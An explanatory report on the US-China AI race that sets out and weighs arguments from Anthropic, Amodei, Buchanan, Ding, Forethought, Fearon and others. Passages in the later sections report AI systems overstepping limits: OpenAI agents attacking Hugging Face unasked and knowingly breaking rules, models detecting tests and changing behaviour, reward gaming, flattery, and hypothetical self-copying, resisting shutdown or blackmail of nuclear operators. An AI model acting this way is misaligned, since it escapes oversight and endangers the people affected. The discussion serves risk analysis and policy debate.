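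Its proposals fall into three groups. The first would stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second would deter distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), for instance by making clear that it is illegal without authorisation. The third would promote exports of American AI. They are meant to widen the lead or spread American systems, and none would require an American company to use the lead for safety.

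### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei has defended chip controls since at least early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that commentators had misunderstood DeepSeek's success. His essays have since dealt increasingly with the dangers of AI itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning about imminent risks. In June, Amodei published an essay on how slowly governments respond to AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he asked for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and a government agency with the power to block them.

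In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

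Amodei still wanted any slowdown to keep Beijing from overtaking the United States and its allies, and he backed chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead proposed slowing development with legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

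The goals in these essays are compatible, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months" and hoped to extend it to between 12 and 24 months. If American companies alone took an extra year or two, they would use up most or all of the lead Anthropic hoped for, and probably more than the lead they had. Amodei says the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. That can be true only if China also slows down, either by agreement or because it lacks chips and access to American models.

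Anthropic's view of distillation makes the second possibility more plausible. If Chinese laboratories keep up largely by copying American models, they will slow down when there is less to copy. But copying would still let them catch up with an American industry that had slowed down, even if not overtake it.

In May Anthropic expected self-improving AI to turn an advantage in compute into a lasting lead, but by November Amodei wanted the law to limit it. A limit that applied only to Americans would leave China free to use the process that was supposed to keep the United States ahead. To avoid that, Amodei needs either Chinese agreement or very effective chip controls.

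The controls may make agreement harder to get. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic argues that Beijing is most likely to cooperate when it is well behind. The White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a little evidence that controls and cooperation can coexist, but Beijing would give up far less by agreeing to a hotline than by accepting a speed limit.

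Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. Amodei's position depends on the belief that careful developers can keep control if they have enough time. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

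### Buchanan and Collins

Buchanan helped create the lead that he now wants the United States to use. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he traces the October 2022 chip controls to a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was important. The group included Tantum Collins, now his co-author. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) expect AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task to give its holder a power "unlike any in history", and they argue that the United States and its allies must not lose the contest.

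Buchanan's advice is close to Aschenbrenner's. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* summarises it as building a technological lead over China and then using it to prioritise safety. Buchanan also warns that Beijing may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI, which gives him another reason to fear a Chinese lead.

The book pays more attention than Aschenbrenner's chapter to what a race could do to democracies. Buchanan and Collins consider this the deepest problem, because almost every decision sets security against liberty or speed against caution. They also think democracies are failing to put AI to use. Buchanan told GZERO Media that the United States must keep AI from concentrating too much power in companies and the state. This requirement addresses the risk of a snap coup, which the four premises leave out. It also makes the task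 harder, because the American government would have to restrain both itself and the companies it depends on to stay ahead.

### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's paper in his ChinAI newsletter within weeks. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company to a church and lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded.

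The deadline has slipped somewhat in Amodei's forecasts. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, but in June he was giving it another one to two years. Ding jokes that AGI is always "two years away from being two years away". That is a little unfair to the new paper, which is set in 2028, because Anthropic expected such AI to have arrived by then, which could mean in 2027.

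Ding's strongest evidence is his study of more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which found that each took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China would have time to develop its own chips and stop relying on foreign suppliers.

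Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster. Amodei argued in 2025 that even with equal models, China could direct more talent and money into military uses and take a "commanding lead". Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. He also rejects the choice between two futures, saying that a China that keeps pace in AI would not necessarily entrench repression around the world, just as the internet did not make China or Russia democratic.

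One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding does address it, pointing to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redesign their jobs, so he expects whole armies to need much longer to adapt. This inference is reasonable for organisations that have to retrain people, but it applies less well to software security. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government could use a similar model to attack without first reorganising its army, though Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

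The charge of dogma is only partly fair. Anthropic considers the objection that controls will push China to make its own chips, and answers that there is little evidence of China catching up. Ding's stronger complaint is that the paper never seriously considers that AI might spread slowly, which would make its case much less urgent.

### Commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from the policies it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its models, and export promotion brings it customers. Ding also notes that the company has hired several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, and that many potential critics work there or hope to. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, Jones (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation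 to serve its own interests. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before a stock-market listing.

Anthropic can point to choices that cost it money. Its representative Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that in September 2025 it became the only frontier company to refuse customers majority-owned by entities in countries such as China, wherever those customers are based. The rules it proposed in June would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would therefore burden Anthropic and spare its small competitors, whereas regulatory capture usually favors large companies over small ones.

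Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, says that restrictions have not slowed China, but his company also has an interest in the debate, since it would profit from selling chips there. Each company's argument matches its interest, so their motives are no guide to which is right. Motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how soon Anthropic's models will become the "country of geniuses in a data center" on which its timetable depends.

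### Would a leader spend its lead?

To pause, a government that had raced out of fear of its rival would have to stop acting on that fear when the stakes were highest. It would probably also not know how far ahead it was. If its analysts estimated the lead at three to eighteen months, a six-month pause would be safe with an eighteen-month lead but would lose a three-month one, and a cautious official would plan for three. Buchanan's White House colleagues worked under a doctrine of keeping "as large a lead as possible", which leaves no lead to spare for a pause, although they did not apply it fully.

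Trump's response to Amodei's September essay is the nearest thing to a real test of whether a democracy would give up some of its lead to slow AI down. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and considers China too far behind for it to endanger the Western lead. Trump nevertheless called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. If a president won't give up a few months when many observers think his country is comfortably ahead, he seems unlikely to do so during an intelligence explosion. This is one response from one president, though, and he might respond differently after a serious accident.

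Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead is still worth having, because a country without one can't pause without falling behind. That is true, but a lead only improves safety if the leading country chooses to pause, which it may never do. Instead of relying on goodwill, Amodei would have the law limit the speed of AI development and outside evaluators inside each company check compliance. A company could then slow down without losing ground to American competitors that ignored the limit. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But a president who feared China could still refuse to sign the law, or repeal it once China drew closer.

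## The case that no state would gain decisive power

A lead in AI is worth racing for only if a state can turn it into power over other states. Several political scientists and economists doubt that any state could gain enough power this way to rule the rest. They argue that turning ideas into factories, weapons or influence takes time, which rivals can use to copy the leader or protect themselves.

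### Five ways AGI could change a state's power

Stokes names five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. He looks for limits on each because he thinks the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

Growth is the broadest of the five. AGI could do the work of skilled people cheaply, and a richer state can buy more of almost everything. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding calls economic power the most "fungible" kind, since a state can convert it into military strength or reputation. But thinking is only one input to an economy. A country with a billion extra engineers but no extra electricity would grow only until its electricity ran short. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI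 to add a few percentage points of growth at best, about what earlier technologies of this kind brought.

A state could also gain influence over information if people around the world relied on its AI for news, schooling and advice. But other governments can block a foreign system or build their own, and people may distrust one they know serves a foreign government. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI to also help individuals and small groups run better influence campaigns, which would spread distrust. That distrust would make public opinion harder for anyone to control, including the leading state.

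New military capabilities have to be manufactured, and armies have to learn to use them. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, a state would still have to build the production line, train the crews and rewrite its plans. Fearon points out that this takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He thinks the biggest military gain may go to the country that uses AGI to make its arms industry far more productive, which depends more on government and society than on the AI. He also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory.

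The fourth mechanism, loss of control, would weaken a state. If a military AI misbehaved and its commanders had to withdraw it, the rival would gain. A much worse failure could harm the rival too, and nobody would gain. An adversary might even cause a failure. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that a flood of falsified sensor data could wear down the safeguards that keep a superintelligent system obedient.

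Political effects could also help or hurt the leading state. AGI might make its government popular by making people richer, or put so many of them out of work that the country turns inward. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the shock. Governments can respond to unrest, and any rival that adopts the same technology will face the same disruption, so the effect on the balance of power may be smaller than the effect within the country. But the first state to get AGI will face these problems without other countries' mistakes to learn from.

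### Ding's diffusion thesis

Ding draws on history to doubt that any state would gain decisive power. The standard explanation of how technology raises one great power above another is that the winner dominates innovation in new, fast-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024) describes a different route through general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity only once they have spread. The advantage then goes to the country that adopts them most widely, even if another country invented them.

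A made-up example shows why. Country A has the best AI, which makes its users 50 per cent more productive, but only 10 per cent of its economy uses it. Country B's AI makes its users only 30 per cent more productive, but 60 per cent of its economy uses it. A's output rises by 5 per cent and B's by 18 per cent.

According to the Elliott School's summary of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding tests the theory with statistics and case studies of past industrial revolutions. One of the cases is Japan, which many people in the 1990s expected to overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* reports Ding's view that Japan was good at innovation but did not overtake the United States because the latter had far more software engineers and computer scientists and could spread computers through its workforce. Ding calls this supply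 of ordinary technical skill "skill infrastructure", and he thinks the United States is better placed than China to build it for AI. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI.

Ding's thesis is a weaker guide to superintelligence than to earlier technologies. Those spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, but an AI that could do the work itself would bring much of the skill with it. The thesis also explains long shifts in economic power, and a weapon can change the balance of power without spreading through an economy, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. Ding's history is good evidence against the idea that the first country to build AGI will automatically be the richest, but it does little to rule out a sudden military breakthrough.

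### What a six-month lead would buy

In the example at the start of this report, country A's research ran ten times as fast as ordinary research, so a six-month lead over country B gave it five years' worth of ordinary research. Extending the example shows when A could use something built from that research. The figures are again illustrative, except for building times. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), gives 2.5 to 6.5 years for a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

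Suppose six months of research gives A a design for sensors that can find submarines. If the factory takes two and a half years to build and testing and deployment take another year, the sensors enter service four years after A began. By then B will have been doing fast research of its own for three and a half years. It may have noticed the factory, guessed its purpose and started building decoys.

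A would still keep its lead despite the delay. If both countries keep researching at the same pace and take equally long to build things, A's newest equipment will always be six months ahead of B's, which at that pace means five years of ordinary progress. The delay does give B warning. But if robots cut A's building and testing time from 42 months to four, the sensors would be working ten months after A began, when B had been doing fast research for only four months. A cyberweapon would need no factory. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far AI can speed up physical work.

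### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, think physical work could speed up enormously. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. It estimates a gain of about tenfold at this stage, with workers twice as productive, organisations running three times as well and twice as many manual workers. In the next stage, robots build robots, and their number could double about once a year, whereas the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports a similar figure from a different method, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself.

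Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether such growth could give a country a decisive strategic advantage without an attack on anyone. Under ordinary growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size as long as both grow at the same rate. Full automation might change that. Output would buy more machines and AI workers, which would produce more output, so growth would accelerate as the economy got larger. The formula is

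Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Take two economies of size 60 and 40 with k = 0.001. They start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the larger has reached 600 and the smaller 100, so a lead of one and a half times has become a lead of six times. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output before year 17, so real growth could follow it only for a while.

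The argument changes if the other countries trade with one another, because they then grow as a single bloc, and a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, would fall behind them. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and it estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. That is roughly what results if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

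No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, already knows. Forethought replies that a country with over half of world output could accept a temporary loss, decouple gradually or demand favourable terms of trade. Such a country might also worry that its own coalition would split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 might later do the same to the remaining 25.

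Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover. American companies would also want to sell AI abroad because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Workers in Germany might follow a superintelligent system's instructions to turn existing factories into robot factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

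An authoritarian state might find that effort easier, since it can order its companies not to sell. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether such a state could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to AGI. To do so, China would need a good enough model, though not necessarily the best one, as well as a great many factories and permission to build more.

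How much a head start in growth matters depends on how soon other countries begin to grow as fast. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its economy every year for two years while the others did not grow, it would then have half of world output. If the others then began doubling every year too, its share would stay at half. That would be an extraordinary change in the balance of power, but its rivals together would still match its output. Its share would rise much further only if its head start were longer or growth kept accelerating.

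All of these growth rates are speculative. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

### Copying, theft and short-lived leads

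The leading state may not keep its secrets for long. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A rival might also learn those secrets without spies. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, which alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A rival can also distil a model that is for sale, or buy a robot and take it apart.

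Stealing the leader's model would shorten the lead but not necessarily end it. If a rival took three months to put the stolen model to work while research ran at ten times its earlier speed, it would start out behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. A rival with only a tenth of the leader's computing chips could also run only about a tenth as many copies of the model.

Spying may also get harder once AI does the research. A reader replying to Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that humans would no longer know the important secrets, so there would be no human spies. A leader further into an intelligence explosion would also be much harder to hack. This reader thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument assumes that the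 AI systems themselves would not leak, and that officials would let them work without many people monitoring them. Until AI does the research, espionage is likely to be a serious threat to any lead, because laboratories will still have thousands of human employees.

Sytsma modelled when a lead in AI fades or compounds. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. By itself, each gap may shrink as the follower catches up. But using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI spreads more widely. The lead compounds when this loop is stronger than the forces that close the gaps, which can happen without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is how much use improves the technology, ρ is how much better technology increases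 use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would change by themselves, both negative here because the gaps would shrink. If both gaps would close at 20 per cent a year, the lead compounds when the product of β and ρ is more than 0.04.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three to 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, however long the head start was. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs in which the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one. These shares depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing technological lead into about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs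 produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold outcomes, and extreme dominance was rare in the rest.

Sytsma also used the model to test resistance by the follower, which took strong measures against the leader's technology, chip supply and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The model leaves out alliances and failures of AI control, and assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour. Its results support the sceptics unless AI progress accelerates itself very strongly, in which case they support Aschenbrenner.

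### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

Even a very rich state with excellent weapons would face rivals that could destroy its cities. Fearon argues that AGI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to change this. Before 1945 a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, but nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

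To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons before launch, stop nearly all of them in flight, or prevent the enemy from giving the order to fire.

To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, a state would first have to find them. Submarines hide in the ocean, and mobile launchers avoid detection by moving around on roads or railways. The Modern War Institute describes how a superintelligence might combine data from many sensors to detect a submarine's wake or tiny changes in water temperature. The state would then have to hit every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at nearly the same time. An attack with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would have only a 37 per cent chance of going entirely to plan. A real attack could succeed despite some failures, but Fearon doubts that even an AGI could estimate the chances of success,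 since nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy.

The defender can also make the search harder. Underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into a satellite feed. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not reach them.

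Fearon notes that an attack on a nuclear command system would disable communications only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 250 parts on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea, by the Modern War Institute's count. Each is a possible way in, which might make an attack easier for a superintelligent hacker, but the defender could disconnect more of the system from outside networks and protect its radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

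Missile defence has to work against an enemy that adapts to it. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, both of which can change course unpredictably. Cheap decoys multiply the targets. Fearon suggests that a state could also do without missiles, by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes or hiding them on the seabed. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence.

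### How many warheads would get through

The average number of warheads that reach their targets is

N(1 − d)(1 − i),

where N is the number the defender has, d is the share the attacker destroys before launch and i is the share of the rest it intercepts. With 1,000 warheads and d = 95 per cent, 50 survive. Interception must exceed 98 per cent for fewer than one to arrive on average. Even that would not be safe. If the attacker intercepts exactly 98 per cent and each interception is independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets through is 64 per cent. The table shows what an attacker would need against 1,000 warheads.

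| Destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Interception rate for one arrival on average | Interception rate for a 99 per cent chance of no arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 50 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 99.9% |

These figures would be very hard to achieve, which supports Fearon on large arsenals. Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. If an attacker destroys 95 per cent of a country's 50 warheads, two or three are left, and intercepting 60 per cent of those leaves one on average. North Korea, Fearon's best example of how nuclear weapons protect a weak state, might therefore be among the first to lose that protection.

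Averages also leave out how the warheads are distributed. Suppose the 1,000 warheads are on ten submarines, 100 on each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, it sinks all ten about 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent, at least 100 warheads survive. But if one new sensor can find any submarine, the chances are not independent and the defender may lose all ten together. Deterrence would then depend on whether the defender also had weapons that this sensor couldn't find.

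### The contrary case

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner does predict such breakthroughs, including impenetrable missile defence, hacking that cripples much of an enemy's armed forces, and new weapons of mass destruction thousands of times as destructive as today's. He also expects "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, the only sensible policy is to destroy every AI project at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

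The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the powers are impossible. The decoys, extra submarines and hidden stores on Fearon's list of countermeasures would also take time to build, and a state that is years behind in research may not know what it needs to hide from. He admits in his discussion of conventional missiles that having time to adjust would help the defender. An attacker with a six-month lead and slow factories would give its rival that time, but one with a three-year lead and robot factories might not.

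A state could partly test a first strike by trying its sensors on its own submarines and then following the enemy's for months. It would learn whether it could find them, but not whether it could destroy them all at once. Air gaps also offer only limited protection. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no connection to the internet. Fearon concedes that he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be a minor concern.

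The Modern War Institute essay takes a middle position. It argues that AI will speed up the old contest between hiding and finding, with each gaining the advantage in turn, so a decisive lead would probably be brief and hard to recognise. That uncertainty could make an attacker hesitate, or it could drive both sides to build more weapons. It might be hard even to know that the contest had entered a new stage. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence.

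Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis and might tempt them to attack a rival's AI project. Fearon's argument is persuasive as long as states keep adapting large nuclear arsenals and the leader's advantage comes gradually. It is much less persuasive for small arsenals, or for an intelligence explosion that speeds up factories as much as research.

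### Gaining power without an attack

A superintelligent adviser might tell its government not to attack. Nuclear threats work best at deterring invasion or destruction. No government could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy its own cities over another country's faster growth or better machines. The leading state could instead let its economy grow, run other countries' banks and power grids on its AI, and offer their governments cheap medicine and energy in return for political support. None of these steps would be worth a nuclear war to a rival, but together they could leave it with few allies and little influence.

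A leading country could make its position permanent by expanding into space. Forethought points out that only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country could use a temporary lead to claim most of the energy in the solar system. If countries instead divided this energy in proportion to their present output, their relative positions would not change, but the leader would keep its share even after the others had caught up in technology.

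Fearon would answer that wealth does not let a state command a nuclear power. The United States has never been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though the US economy is hundreds of times as large. A nuclear-armed rival of a state with superintelligence could also keep its territory and its government. But North Korea has little say in how the rest of the world is run, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Those countries would depend on a nuclear ally's promise to defend them, while that ally's economy fell further behind the superintelligent state's every year.

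Growth could also eventually wear down the deterrent. If the leader had 100 times its rival's income, investing a tenth of that income would mean spending ten times the rival's entire annual output. The leader could then pay for more sensors and interceptors than the rival could counter with decoys. The rival would see this coming and would have to decide, while its weapons still worked, whether to strike, bargain or accept the loss of its deterrent.

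## The case that racing is the greatest danger

A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike while it still can. Opponents of racing see war as one of three ways a contest for superintelligence could end in disaster. The country that started the race could also lose it, or nobody could end up in control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues call these dangers the "triple risk" and consider loss of control potentially by far the worst, because it could cause human extinction.

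Opponents of racing can accept that superintelligence might give its holder enormous power. Several accept most of the democracies-first premises but still argue against racing. Nobody has yet raced to superintelligence, so they rely on theoretical arguments, game theory and the behaviour of today's AI companies.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

An American crash programme to build superintelligence might make the Chinese monopoly it was meant to prevent more likely. If China is not already trying hard to reach superintelligence first, the programme might persuade it to try, and China could win the race.

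War could start in several ways besides a first strike on a nuclear arsenal. Military AI will speed up fighting and leave commanders less time to think, so governments might hand some nuclear launch decisions to machines. Several have given assurances that they won't, but Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its own launches. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could both enter a crisis expecting to win, especially if one did not know that the other's hackers were already inside its networks.

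Loss of control begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system earns rewards for results that look right. Capable systems often earn them in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that some systems knowingly break rules to do this. Training also rewards behaviour regardless of the reason for it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Tests are only a partial check, because frontier systems can often detect a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

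A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. The system's operators could not count on switching it off. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it on.

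All of this could happen without a race, but a race makes it more likely. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a country that badly wants to be first has a reason to skip some of the safety work. It will also be less willing to share safety research with its rival or to let outsiders examine what it is doing.

The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If ten projects decide independently whether to take a dangerous step, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only 35 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to build a frontier system today, though, so the number able to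 take such a step is probably much smaller.

There is some evidence that competition already shortens safety work. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that around 2023 companies sometimes held a model back for many months of testing, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. Better procedures explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that they can't explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Brundage adds that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. A government might be more careful than these companies, which are competing for customers, if it thought a system could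 destroy the country, or less careful if it thought its rival was about to have one.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. The case for racing depends on both assumptions, but they argue that the same assumptions make a race self-defeating.

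Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence. If China's leaders share the two assumptions, they will see the project as a threat to their country's survival and may attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence can do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
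- The United States might hide the project. But China could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it could win the race itself. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the results, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

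The assumptions also make loss of control worse and more likely. If an AI that could defeat any army disobeyed, no army could stop it. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals would have time to respond to gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the developer very little time to check whether its methods of control still worked. Even an obedient superintelligence could make a snap coup far easier in the country that built it.

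The trap argument applies to people who hold both assumptions firmly, as Aschenbrenner does. Anthropic, which expects a contest with no definite end, could accept much of the argument and still support chip controls. Katzke and Futerman argue only against a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from an effort to keep a general technological lead over China.

Katzke and Futerman may also be too quick to rule out the possibility that an American project would not lead to war. China could believe it was losing the race and still not attack, because bombing the data centres of a nuclear power might start a nuclear war. They reply that a limited strike or a cyberattack might seem less dangerous to China than permanent insecurity. That would depend on how sure China's leaders were that the American project would succeed, and it would be hard for them to be certain.

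### Costs that an obedient AI would not remove

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's interest, even if the country would probably win. They use "racing" to mean acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, which involves refusing to slow down and trying to slow competitors.

They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI could seize power. People could use an obedient AI for terrible ends. A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Many smaller disruptions could pile up until society broke down. Or people could hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until humans no longer controlled anything important. If each had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) and they were independent,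 the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. Solving the alignment problem would prevent only the seizure of power by a misaligned AI.

The remedies for the other four dangers are largely laws, agreements and changes to institutions. These take years and need public debate, which the secrecy of a race makes harder.

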